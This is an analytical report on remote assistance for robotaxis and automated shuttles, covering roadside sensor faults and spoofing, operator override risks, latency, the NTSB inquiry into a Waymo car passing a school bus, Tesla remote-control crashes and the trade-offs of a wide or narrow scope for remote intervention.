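A digital signature, like the authentication of an operator's commands, shows who sent a message but not whether the message is true. If an attacker takes over a roadside unit's software, the unit will sign false data with its genuine key. Wang et al. and Zhang et al. both assume this kind of attacker.

Signed data can also be wrong without an attack. A lorry may knock a camera out of position, or snow may cover a lens. *Roadside LiDAR for Cooperative Safety Auditing at Urban Intersections* (Shang and Li, 2026) analysed real data from a junction in New York and had to correct for broken tracks, spurious collision warnings and false conflicts between vehicles in separate lanes.

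Small timing differences between units can cause errors in a car's measured position. When the Waterloo units recorded independently, their timing differed by up to nearly 100 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in that time. Unless the software corrects for this, the error is larger than the half-metre shifts in Zhang and colleagues' attack. Triggering the units together reduced the difference to less than 20 milliseconds.

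Zhang and colleagues mention that special hardware could prove that a roadside unit is running the approved software. This would catch some intrusions but not a camera that points the wrong way. To detect a misaimed camera, the ADS needs a second view of the same place, from its own sensors or from a roadside unit that doesn't have the same fault.

### Equipment that the ADS needs

Some roadside equipment is necessary because the ADS could not perform a manoeuvre safely without it. Other equipment is redundant because it only confirms what the vehicle's own sensors detect.

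| Problem | If the ADS needs the equipment | If the equipment is redundant |
|---|---|---|
| The data stop | The vehicle has to slow down, stop or avoid the place | The vehicle can continue with its own sensors |
| The data are false | The vehicle may have nothing to compare them with | A comparison can reveal the error, if the software makes one |

At Waterloo, the roadside units were almost redundant as the shuttle entered the roundabout and almost necessary a few seconds later, when it was inside, so a manufacturer can't sensibly assign them to one category for a whole route. DGITM's possible exception for redundant devices accounts for this by requiring redundancy at the time of the manoeuvre.

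Redundancy also depends on how the software merges the data. Wang and colleagues' results show that false outside data can remove the vehicle's own detections, so a roadside camera installed only to confirm those detections could end up removing them. One safeguard would be to let roadside data add objects but never remove any that the vehicle has detected itself. False objects could still make the vehicle brake unnecessarily, which is dangerous on a fast road but usually less dangerous than failing to detect a pedestrian.

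The vehicle could also ignore outside data whenever its own sensors are sufficient. Zhang and colleagues consider this possible in principle, but nobody has found a reliable way to do it without missing hidden objects. The vehicle may be unable to detect that its view is incomplete, since a van with a cyclist behind it can look the same to its sensors as a van with nothing behind it.

### When an operator overrides the equipment

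A remote operator can free a vehicle that would otherwise stay stuck by disconnecting a faulty device. Disconnecting the device differs from approving a path because it changes the information the ADS uses to plan every later path.

Suppose a shuttle stops in the Waterloo roundabout because the roadside units report a car that the operator can't see on video. If the car doesn't exist, disconnecting the units solves the problem, but the shuttle also loses everything else they detect. By Ning and colleagues' measure, all the people waiting to cross would be visible only 33% of the time, down from 86%.

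The reported car may also be real. If the operator's video comes from the shuttle, it has much the same blind spots as the shuttle's other sensors, so the car's absence from the video is weak evidence of a fault. Roadside sensors are most useful in those blind spots, where the operator has the least information. Video from a second roadside unit would help the operator more than another look through the shuttle's cameras.

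It may also be hard to tell which device is at fault. The Waterloo shuttle receives data from eight units as a single merged scene. One switch for the whole scene would be easy to use, but turning off a faulty unit's data would also discard the data from the seven working units. Separate switches would avoid this, but the operator would have to work out which unit was faulty while traffic waited.

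Blocking a traffic light's message can make a vehicle more or less cautious. If the operator blocks a false green message, the vehicle stops. If the transmitter is stuck on red and the operator sees a green light, blocking the message lets the vehicle go. That decision depends much more on the operator's judgement, and a company could require a second check for it.

Replacing a source gives the operator more power than disconnecting it, because the operator chooses the data that the ADS relies on. An intruder in the control centre could do the same. The attackers in the perception studies had to craft false data that would get past the software that merges it, but someone with access to an operator's controls could switch off a sensor that covers the road around a corner, perhaps for every vehicle approaching that junction.

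Several limits would reduce the harm. The ADS could drive more slowly after a disconnection, or treat a manoeuvre that needs the missing sensor as outside its ODD. DGITM proposes that operators change perception only while the vehicle is stationary and the ADS inactive. This would prevent a sudden loss of information during a turn, although the vehicle would still set off with less information. A disconnection could also expire after a few minutes, so that an operator's response to a brief fault doesn't affect vehicles for the rest of the day.

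### Who updates the equipment and who is liable

A robotaxi company controls its own software but usually not the city's traffic lights. If the city changes a junction's layout or installs new signal software, messages that were correct the day before may no longer match the road. CEN's *Road infrastructure* (2022), a technical report from a European standards body, treats real-time agreement between the road and its digital copy as necessary. Before traffic encounters a change, the road authority therefore has to tell every company that uses the data.

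A company that discovers a security flaw in a roadside camera may have no right to repair it and can only stop using the camera until the owner fixes the flaw. The company then has to suspend part of its service, unless redundant equipment lets its vehicles operate without the camera. This is a strong practical argument for designing vehicles that don't depend on devices their operator can't maintain.

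Liability is harder to settle when several organisations handle the same data. The Waterloo network uses municipal light poles, a university's sensors, a commercial mobile network and a cloud server that merges the results. If such a system failed to report a pedestrian before a crash, the cause could be a badly aimed sensor, a late message, a fault in the merging software or an operator who had disconnected the unit. Each organisation may hold only the records for its own part.

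Roadside sensors can help investigators too. Shang and Li used theirs to examine a close encounter between a heavy vehicle and a bicycle. The time to collision never became critical when they measured only along the direction of travel, but it fell below one second when they included sideways movement. They see analysing events afterwards in this way as a practical way to audit shared perception. But the record is less independent if the vehicle was using the same sensor to drive, because a fault in that sensor could both cause a crash and conceal its cause.

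## Can the vehicle refuse a wrong or late instruction?

An automated vehicle can refuse an instruction that its own sensors contradict, such as a path through a parked car. It is much less able to refuse a wrong answer to its own request for help, because it usually requests help only when it can't interpret the scene. This is also a security weakness, because an attacker with a valid login passes every check on the sender's identity, and the vehicle can then check only the content of the command.

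### What the vehicle checks

The ADS's most important check is to compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect. It keeps checking as it drives, so it can wait or replan if a pedestrian steps out after the operator approves the path. Waymo writes that it confirms in every software release cycle that its cars refuse unsafe paths. None of the seven letters to Senator Markey includes results from such tests, for example how many bad suggestions the software accepted.

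May Mobility also blocks commands that have expired. An expiry time protects against an answer that was right when the operator gave it but arrived after the scene had changed. This requires the vehicle and the control centre to have synchronised clocks, and Shi and colleagues list clock synchronisation among the possible functions of an onboard safety unit.

An instruction based on old information can still pass an expiry check if the time limit starts when the operator clicks. An operator might study a frozen picture for eight seconds and then send a new approval. To prevent this, the reply would have to include the time of the last image on the operator's screen. Zoox writes that its robotaxis would not act on guidance from stale video if it conflicted with reality, but that depends on the robotaxi detecting the conflict.

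Limits on speed and distance, such as Tesla's for remote driving, reduce the harm from a bad command but do not enable the vehicle to detect one. Shi and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could also lower its maximum speed as objects get closer.

| Check | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Collision check | A path through an object that the sensors detect | An illegal path that is physically clear; an object that the operator has told the ADS to ignore |
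| Speed and distance limits | Severe harm from a bad command | A slow collision, or a car left in a worse place |
| Expiry time | An answer that arrives late | A new answer based on an old picture; a wrong answer that arrives on time |
| Replanning | A plan that no longer suits the traffic | A mistake about something that the ADS can't judge |
| Safe stop after a lost link | Driving on without help that the vehicle needs | A wrong instruction over a working link; a bad stopping place |

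An attacker who knows the checks can choose instructions that always fall into the right-hand column, while an honest operator's mistakes do so only some of the time.

### When the vehicle depends on the answer

Majstorović and Diermeyer (2023), in *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles*, divide responsibility for safety and legality between the vehicle and the operator. Their system, demonstrated in simulation, helps a vehicle that can't continue without leaving its ODD, for instance because something blocks its lane. The software temporarily expands the map to include places the vehicle would not normally drive, such as parking areas and pavements, and may allow it to cross a solid line. It then sends the operator up to three paths, with the limits each one breaks. The vehicle checks the operator's choice, asks again if the choice is invalid,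 and can start a minimal risk manoeuvre at any time.

The software recommends the route with the lowest total cost, which it calculates for each stretch of road:

Cost = *w*₁ × distance + *w*₂ ÷ preference

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ determine how much a short route matters compared with an acceptable one. A bus driveway has a higher preference value than a pavement, so the formula penalises it less. As published, the formula adds preference values together, so it can penalise a stretch that needs two exceptions less than an equally long stretch that needs only one of them. An operator who routinely accepts the recommended path would miss errors of this kind.

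In this design the vehicle is responsible for driving and safety, and the operator for the legality of leaving the ODD. The vehicle still responds to objects as usual, so it can refuse to hit a pedestrian on the pavement. But it has no independent basis for refusing to drive on the pavement, because the operator makes that decision.

An instruction to ignore a detected object is more dangerous because it weakens the collision check. If the operator mistakes a concrete block for a cardboard box, the ADS may discard the detection that would have stopped the car.

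The monitoring that Shi and colleagues require outside the ODD may not help much at short range. Suppose messages take 250 milliseconds in each direction and the operator needs one second to react. A car at 10 km/h would travel 4.2 metres before the stop order arrived, and the obstacle may be only two or three metres away. At 2 mph (about 3 km/h), the car would travel 1.3 metres. A company could also limit the instruction to one object and one pass, and have the ADS cancel it if the object moves.

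### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving east in Austin, Texas. An oncoming school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped.

The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating the case (HWY26FH007). According to its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other cars also passed the bus, four of them before the agent answered. There was no crash.

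The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo car's query to the remote agent. This is plausible, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. The same traffic may have influenced the agent, since drivers don't normally drive past a bus with its stop arms out.

Waymo assured Markey that its ADS refuses path suggestions that are unsafe in real-time conditions. In Austin, the agent only answered a factual question and did not suggest a path. The NTSB mentions nothing in the car's way, so a collision check would probably have found no reason to stop. If a child had run out from in front of the bus, the car would have had to detect the child in time. The law requires drivers to wait so that a child's safety does not depend on timely detection.

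The case therefore contradicts the claim, which Markey's office attributes to all seven companies, that the ADS would ignore dangerous advice. It doesn't disprove their narrower claim that the vehicles avoid obstacles whatever the operator advises.

Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US licence, whether high latency had left the agent with outdated information, and why the car followed the advice. The NTSB doesn't mention a licence, but the agent worked in Michigan, so the case is not evidence against Waymo's overseas centres. A short network delay is an unlikely explanation, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past.

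It is less clear how much the answer influenced the car. Markey's office writes that the car relied on incorrect information, but NTSB says only that it set off after the answer. Waymo's software had made the same mistake before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect that could make cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while its signals were still active. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 10 December, about a month before the incident. The agent, the software or both may have been at fault.

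The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It is also investigating similar incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route, and intends to issue safety recommendations. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case on 25 March. The investigation could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so the findings may not appear until 2027.

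Waymo told CBS News that its cars had caused no collisions in these incidents and that it was confident they performed better than human drivers around school buses. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA is examining whether the 2025 recall worked, as Chen (2026) explains in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

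### Weighing the answer against the vehicle's own evidence

An ADS could weigh an operator's answer as evidence instead of simply accepting it. Suppose, in an invented example, that the ADS estimates a 70% chance that a bus's signals are active, and the operator answers "No". The ADS could combine that answer with its own estimate, assuming the operator is equally likely to be wrong whether the signals are on or off.

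| Agent's error rate | Chance that the signals are active despite the "No" |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 1% | 2.3% |
| 1 in 2,300 | 0.1% |

For the 1% row, the probability of a wrong "No" is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, and that of a correct one is 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.297. Even with a very good agent, then, 2.3% of "No" answers would be wrong, and the car would be about to pass a bus illegally. Grabbe and colleagues' estimates of operator error, which range from 1% to 30% for related decisions, suggest that one answer is not enough here.

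A second agent would help if the two made independent mistakes, but both might misread the same glare or blurred video, which could also be why the ADS was unsure. The car could instead stay put until the bus leaves or its signals clearly change. This is safer for children, though the car could wait a long time behind a broken-down bus.

### How far a car travels during the delay

Markey asked the companies for their average and worst-case latencies. The table combines their letters with follow-up answers that his office published, and adds the distance a car covers during each delay. All the latencies are one-way.

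| Reported latency | Delay (ms) | Distance at 10 km/h | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motional, operator to vehicle | 80 | 0.2 m | 1.1 m |
| May Mobility, usual range | 100–140 | 0.3–0.4 m | 1.4–1.9 m |
| Waymo, US centres (median) | 150 | 0.4 m | 2.1 m |
| Nuro | 200 | 0.6 m | 2.8 m |
| Waymo, overseas centres (median) | 250 | 0.7 m | 3.5 m |
| Motional, vehicle to operator | 300 | 0.8 m | 4.2 m |
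| Zoox, worst case | 333 | 0.9 m | 4.6 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 | 1.4 m | 6.9 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave neither a typical nor a worst-case latency. Tesla's omission matters more because Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote operators drive. Waymo gave only medians, and half of all messages take at least that long. May Mobility's worst-case latency is about four times its usual latency. If latency on Waymo's overseas connection varied as much, its worst case would be about one second.

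The video reaches a remote driver late, and the driver's command then reaches the car late. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way and a one-second reaction, a car at 50 km/h travels 20.8 metres before it starts to brake, compared with 13.9 metres with an equally quick driver on board. A remote driver also steers according to where the car was a moment ago, and so may steer too far and have to correct again.

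While a stationary car waits for advice, other road users keep moving, but the ADS can check its latest sensor data before it sets off. Most of the wait is the operator's thinking time. If an agent takes five seconds to answer, the extra 100 milliseconds each way from Waymo's overseas centres adds about 4% to the wait. Markey's office is right that overseas latency is higher, but the difference is probably minor for advice to a stationary car.

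Delay matters more if the car keeps moving while it waits for an instruction. The operator may then be looking at an image of a place the car has already passed, and an instruction such as "go left" could apply to the wrong gap.

### Where the 300-millisecond figure comes from

Markey's office reports that research suggests a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Its source is *Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019), a driving-simulator study of 28 people. In his February letter, Markey had described the finding more cautiously, as a reduction in driving performance, which is closer to what the experiment showed.

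*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) summarises the 2019 results. Participants drove with delays of 0, 150 and 300 milliseconds in tasks such as parking, a double bend and a course of pylons. The 150-millisecond delay made no significant difference. The 300-millisecond delay clearly worsened driving, especially around the pylons, but was often tolerable in simple or slow tasks. *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (Neumeier, 2019), a set of slides by the study's lead author, lists 300 milliseconds as "tolerable", based on a user study, but sets a maximum of 250.

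Trautmannsheimer and colleagues ran a simulator study with 25 people, who drove through roadworks, pedestrian crossings and other difficult scenes with higher- or lower-quality video. The equipment already had a delay of about 413 milliseconds, and the researchers added 100 or 300 more, for a total of roughly 500 or 700 milliseconds. Longer delay and poorer video each increased the operator's workload and modestly affected performance.

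With 300 milliseconds of added delay and the better video, participants drove within 2 km/h of their speed in the best conditions, but with the poorer video they did not. Someone who sees hazards later should probably drive more slowly, so the similar speed doesn't show that the longer delay was safe.

The existing 413 milliseconds also show why a single limit can mislead. An experiment may report only the delay it adds, while a company may report the one-way time between vehicle and operator, so Motional's 300 milliseconds and the 300 in the simulators are different measurements. The legal standard Markey plans to propose would have to specify where the measurement starts and ends.

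Markey's office acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous level of latency for remote assistance. When an agent is advising a stationary vehicle, picture quality may matter more than latency. For example, an agent who has to tell whether a bus's lights are flashing needs a clear picture more than one that arrives a tenth of a second sooner. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which heavily degraded video significantly lengthened reaction times.

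### A lost link or no answer

If the connection fails while an operator is helping, Motional's cars perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, whereas Waymo's can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Waymo's approach is less likely to block a lane, but it requires an ADS that can still handle the road ahead.

Markey's office objects that these plans assume a vehicle can pull over without guidance. The criticism is fair when the vehicle asked for help because it was stuck. A vehicle that has stopped across a junction and can't find a way out will stay there if it loses the link.

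During remote driving the vehicle also has to detect a lost link quickly, because nobody else is steering. Its stopping distance is *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* the time it takes to detect the failure and *a* the braking rate. If detection takes half a second and the car brakes at 3 m/s², it travels about 5.6 metres before stopping from 10 mph (16 km/h), Tesla's limit, and about 0.6 metres from 2 mph, the speed of Waymo's shoulder tool. A low speed limit therefore protects people even if the software is slow to detect the lost link.

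EU safety assessments must cover three remote-operation failures. Two of them, a lost connection and an absent operator, are fairly easy to judge. A tester can cut the link at different points in a manoeuvre, or leave a request unanswered, and see whether the vehicle comes to a safe stop or stays safely stopped.

Operator error is harder to test because the result depends on which errors the tester chooses. Refusing a path through a parked car is an easy test, since the vehicle's sensors can detect the car. DGITM's proposed grid of scenarios doesn't sort the operator's mistakes by whether the ADS could detect them. A more demanding test would place a school bus with flashing lights beside a clear lane, have the operator answer "No", and check whether the vehicle stays where it is.

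## When is an added intervention worth its risks?

The vehicle's checks and the operator's judgement can both fail, so every function that a company gives its remote operators carries some risk. The function is worth adding if it prevents more harm than it causes. For one function over one year, the comparison is:

Net benefit = harm avoided − harm from added workload − (chance of a breach × vehicles reachable × harm per vehicle)

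The harm avoided is the number of times the intervention is used multiplied by the average harm each use prevents. A company should measure this against what would happen with the next best response, such as sending a technician, because a stopped car would rarely stay stranded forever without the intervention. The reachable vehicles are those an intruder could harm before the company shut the intruder out.

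### An example with invented numbers

Suppose operators use a function 10,000 times a year and each use avoids 0.001 units of harm on average, for a total of 10 units. The added workload costs 2 units, because busier operators make more mistakes on other requests. That leaves 8 units to set against the security risk. If a breach causes 1 unit of harm per vehicle, the function breaks even at these yearly chances of a breach:

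| Vehicles an intruder can reach | Harm from one breach | Break-even chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 units | 0.8% |
| 100 | 100 units | 8% |
| 10 | 10 units | 80% |

Limiting an intruder's reach can therefore matter as much as keeping the intruder out. With a 2% chance of a breach and 1,000 vehicles within reach, the expected loss is 20 units a year. A better login check that halves the chance of a breach cuts the loss to 10 units, still more than the 8 available. Keeping the old login check but limiting the reach to 100 vehicles cuts the loss to 2 units.

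A limit on each operator's login does not stop an intruder on the server that sends commands to the whole fleet. Each vehicle can enforce a stronger limit by accepting commands only in reply to its own open requests for help. Operators could still share one pool of requests, and an intruder could command only the vehicles that were waiting for help.

The result is just as sensitive to the benefit. If each use avoids 0.0003 units instead of 0.001, only 1 unit remains after subtracting the effect of workload, and with 1,000 vehicles within reach the break-even chance falls to 0.1%. At 0.0002 units per use, the function isn't worth having even if nobody attacks it.

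### Why the chance of a breach is hard to estimate

A record without breaches is weak evidence that the chance of one is low. A company with an 8% yearly chance of a breach would still have a 66% chance of getting through five years without one. With a 0.8% yearly chance, it would have a 96% chance. Both companies would probably have clean records, although the function might be worth having only at the lower risk.

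Unlike faulty sensors, attackers also adapt. If a company protects its logins well, attackers may target its software supplier instead. A function that can stop every robotaxi in a city is also a more attractive target for extortion than one that can release a single car, so the chance of a breach probably rises with the number of vehicles the function can reach. If so, limiting that number also makes a breach less likely, a benefit the example leaves out.

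An average annual loss doesn't show how losses are spread over time. A 0.8% annual chance of losing 1,000 units averages 8 units a year, but it means no loss in most years and a citywide disaster about once in 125 years. A city could reasonably refuse an intervention with that risk even where the formula shows that its expected benefit equals its expected loss.

A company may also count only its own costs, and would then undervalue a function that clears the road for others. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, writes that existing California law does not require companies to help on the scene when their vehicles crash or block a road, so local emergency staff may have to deal with them. Conklin lobbies for the state's cities, which support a bill to change this.

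### How workload and security affect each other

Workload and security risks can make each other worse, although the formula treats them as separate. A tired operator is more likely to miss a warning about a strange login or fail to notice that the video has frozen. An operator who has dismissed 99 false alarms will probably dismiss the hundredth alarm too, even if it is real.

Security steps take operators' time. In the earlier invented example, 1.2 requests per vehicle-hour kept the 70 operators busy 86% of the time. If a security step added ten seconds to each 60-second request, all 70 would be busy constantly and the queue would grow without limit. Under that pressure, operators might look for ways around the step, such as leaving a session open for a colleague.

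Applying the step only to dangerous commands avoids most of this. If one request in 20 needs it, the average request takes half a second longer.

Some companies have measures that address both operator workload and cybersecurity. Aurora trains its specialists in managing fatigue, lets them take time off for it and promises not to punish anyone who reports it. It also restricts personal devices and irrelevant conversation in the workspace, which reduces distraction and probably makes it harder to photograph a screen. May Mobility has a dedicated cybersecurity centre that monitors traffic between its vehicles and its remote assistance systems, so agents busy helping vehicles need not be the first to notice an attack. Neither company has published evidence of how well these measures work.

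### Does remote intervention prevent injuries?

There is little evidence that remote intervention prevents injuries, as opposed to delays. The best-known safety figures describe whole services rather than remote intervention alone. Waymo claims 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than the average human driver over 127 million miles, according to Fortune (2026). Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes.

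Both figures combine the effects of the software, the sensors, the choice of roads and the remote staff, so they can't show what one more remote function would add. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune, doubted that anyone yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent human-driven trip. The insurance study came out after his remark and may partly resolve his doubt. Streetsblog USA adds that crash statistics leave out blocked bike lanes and obstructed emergency crews. Remote operators are well placed to reduce these problems, so crash figures may understate the operators' value.

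In *Investigating levels of remote operation in high-level on-road autonomous vehicles* (2024), Parr, Harvey and colleagues consider it unlikely that a remote operator could understand a collision quickly enough to change what happens in its first moments. A safe stop gives the operator time to work out what is going on. Any injuries the operator prevents are therefore likely to be later ones, for instance if another car hits the stopped vehicle, an ambulance can't get past or a passenger climbs out into traffic.

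*When Stopping Fails* collects incidents that could lead to such injuries. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach, in travel lanes on narrow streets. In 2024 several cars pulled over during severe weather in Austin and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. The survey selects cases in which stopping caused trouble, so it can't show how often stopping does so. It also doesn't test whether a remote operator would have done better.

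One of the survey's cases did involve an injury. A human driver hit a pedestrian, and an automated vehicle then dragged the person. The survey's account is inconsistent, because its text attributes the harm to a sudden stop while its table describes the dragging. If the vehicle's movement caused the harm, the useful remote function would have been a veto that kept the vehicle still until someone had looked underneath. An operator could do this without being able to drive the vehicle remotely.

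A company could produce better evidence by introducing a function in randomly chosen districts first and comparing them with the others. Serious injuries are so rare that even a large fleet might need years to show a difference, but a change in how long vehicles block lanes could show within weeks. Outsiders can't estimate the benefit per use from existing data, since all seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their operators intervene.

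### Five crashes under remote control

The evidence of harm from remote driving is more specific. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) counts five crashes under remote control among Tesla's 36 robotaxi incident reports to NHTSA. The table adds details from Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) and UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*.

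| Date and place | Why the operator stepped in, or what the car was doing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The safety monitor on board couldn't get the car to proceed | It mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The car needed help with navigation | It hit a construction barrier at 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | It went onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump |
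| August 2026, Dallas | The car was wedged between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV | It touched the SUV at about 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | The car was going through an alley | It hit a dumpster at about 1 mph |

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the first two cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. The monitor in the July 2025 crash had minor injuries, according to Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control*. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* also mentions minor injuries in an incident that month but doesn't identify the incident.

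Lambert correctly writes that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, but companies file these reports because of crashes, so takeovers that went well would not appear in them. Tesla has not said how many takeovers there were in total. Five crashes would be alarming in 100 takeovers but might be a good record in 50,000, especially if many of the other takeovers cleared a blocked road.

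In the reports, the two fastest crashes happened close to Tesla's 10 mph cap. A lower cap would probably have made both milder, since a car at 9 mph has about 20 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 2 mph. But it would not have prevented the two crashes in August, in which the operator had to judge a narrow gap from a screen.

All five obstacles were stationary, the kind that a vehicle's own collision check should be good at detecting. This is a reason to keep the check active while a person drives and to let it stop the car.

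### Ways to get the benefit with less risk

A company that wants to help stuck vehicles has several options besides full remote driving, and can combine them.

| Design | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance only | Neither staff nor intruders can steer | Some stuck vehicles need a person on site |
| Low-speed driving as a last resort | Can clear a road without waiting for on-site help | Slow collisions; a more valuable channel to attack |
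| Action only at standstill | No sudden change to a moving vehicle | No help for a vehicle that is heading into danger |
| Two-person approval | One stolen login or careless click is not enough | A second person's time and a slower reply |
| Redundant sensors on the vehicle | Fewer requests caused by one dirty or broken sensor | Equipment on every vehicle; little help with a puzzling scene |
| More onboard capability | Less work and fewer occasions for error | Slow to develop; remaining requests are harder |

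Guidance is the better default when it works. Tener and Lanir point out that giving a command such as "bypass from left" takes much less time than steering the car past an obstacle, which shortens the queue. Parr and colleagues note, however, that guidance may be unsuitable when the operator has to react too quickly to wait for the vehicle's suggestions.

Low-speed driving could cover some of those cases, but its channel stays open to attackers even if the staff almost never use it.

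A rule against acting on moving vehicles makes sense for changing the sensors or releasing a vehicle after a stop. It would be a mistake to apply it to the stop command, because an operator who sees smoke coming from a wheel has to be able to stop the car while it is moving.

Two-person approval is practical only for rare commands. In the example of 3,000 vehicles that each make one 60-second request per hour, having a second person spend a minute on every request would raise the number of operators needed from 50 to 100. Doing so for only one request in 100 would add half an operator's work. Two people at neighbouring desks may also get into the habit of approving each other's decisions without checking them, which would remove most of the protection but not the delay.

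More onboard capability reduces both operator workload and the need for risky remote functions, but companies can't count on having it soon. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with junctions where a person directs traffic. California had banned the cars from its freeways earlier that month after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended interstate driving nationwide.

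Operators can also keep vehicles off difficult roads. This removes the requests that would come from those roads, but it leaves passengers with longer trips or no service. It wouldn't have removed the problem of police directing traffic, because that also happens on local streets.

### The case for a wide scope

Supporters of a wide scope point to the variety of things that go wrong on a road. For *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 safety experts at the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham, England, where an automated shuttle is due to run. The experts described 105 situations that might challenge the shuttle, 87 of which combined at least two of three difficulties: perceiving something, manoeuvring and deciding what to do. The situations included carpet rolls lying on the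 road, a forklift on the wrong side and staff sending traffic through car parks to make room for a longer queue.

Medojevic and colleagues conclude that operators need flexible tasks and smooth transitions between monitoring, assisting and intervening. An operator whose only options are for handling a row of cones may be unable to help when a forklift approaches head-on.

Tesla's case for remote driving as a last resort is the most practical version of this argument. If the alternative is leaving a car in a junction, driving it out slowly may well be worth a small risk of denting a parked car. *When Stopping Fails* also supports remote guidance and teleoperation, because a stopped vehicle leaves emergency crews and other drivers to deal with the problem.

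However, varied situations may need only a few commands. "Wait", "pass on the left" and "take another route" would deal with many of the Birmingham cases. Medojevic and colleagues also accept that a remote operator can't help in some situations. When a stag jumps a fence onto the road, the ADS has to brake long before anyone in a control centre could respond. Their catalogue comes from people's experience of ordinary traffic rather than from vehicles' requests for help, so we can't tell from it how often an extra command would be useful.

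The five crashes are the obvious objection to Tesla's argument, because they show that a person who takes over a stuck car can make its situation worse.

### The case for a narrow scope

The best argument for a narrow scope of remote intervention is that a company doesn't have to estimate the chance of an attack on a function that doesn't exist. Aurora, for example, claims that nobody can drive its trucks remotely, and May Mobility writes that its agents have "zero direct access" to the controls for speed, braking and steering.

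A short list of functions is also easier to test, because six functions can interact in 15 pairs, while ten can interact in 45. It leaves operators with fewer rarely used controls to remember, which partly addresses DGITM's warning about cognitive load.

Streetsblog USA argues for a slightly different approach, in which a remote helper has defined powers. Regulators would know which actions the helper can authorise, how the company logs them and how quickly it can withdraw the authority. The list of permitted actions could be long, provided that the company could account for each one. Aurora already does part of this logging. It records every session from the moment a specialist opens the software and links the session to that person's user ID.

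One weakness of the narrow scope is that advice can be dangerous too, as the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin suggests. A company that doesn't let its operators steer still has to check what their answers can cause.

The other weakness is that someone has to move the vehicles that advice can't free. California's SB 1246 gives an idea of the effort involved. According to CalMatters, companies would have to dispatch local technicians immediately after a crash or a request from emergency officials. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances*, from the senator's office, says first responders can't be left on hold or trying to work out how to move a vehicle. The bill would also require companies to tell local authorities where their vehicles are and what state they are in during a system-wide failure.

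Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that the bill would require technicians to be able to respond within ten minutes, regardless of geography or traffic. The limit is demanding, but companies choose where they operate and could keep their vehicles within reach of a technician.

The foundation's other objection is stronger. The version it criticises requires at least one remote worker for every three vehicles, whether the worker drives or only advises. A company that gave up remote driving would still need the same minimum number of remote workers, so the rule would weaken one of the incentives to limit what those workers can do.

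### When a vehicle is stranded in a dangerous place

Removing a function also creates risks, because vehicles it would have freed stay stopped for longer. Suppose a car stops in a lane that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour. About 17 vehicles will have to brake or change lanes if an operator moves it after one minute, and about 170 if a technician takes ten minutes. The danger is greater just beyond a bend or on a railway crossing. A passenger may also decide to get out and walk.

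Most uses of a function are not serious, so limiting it to the serious ones could keep most of the benefit. In the invented example, 10,000 uses avoided 10 units of harm. Suppose that ten of those uses involved a car in a dangerous place and avoided 0.8 units each, while the rest only saved people time and avoided 0.0002 units each. The ten serious cases then account for 8 of the 10 units.

A company could restrict the function to those cases. If workload, mostly training, then subtracted 1 unit, 7 units would remain. Suppose also that vehicles accepted the command only after stopping in a live lane and requesting help, and that no more than five were ever in that position at once. A breach would do 5 units of harm, so the function would be worth having even with one breach every year, as long as the company removed the intruder before more vehicles got stuck.

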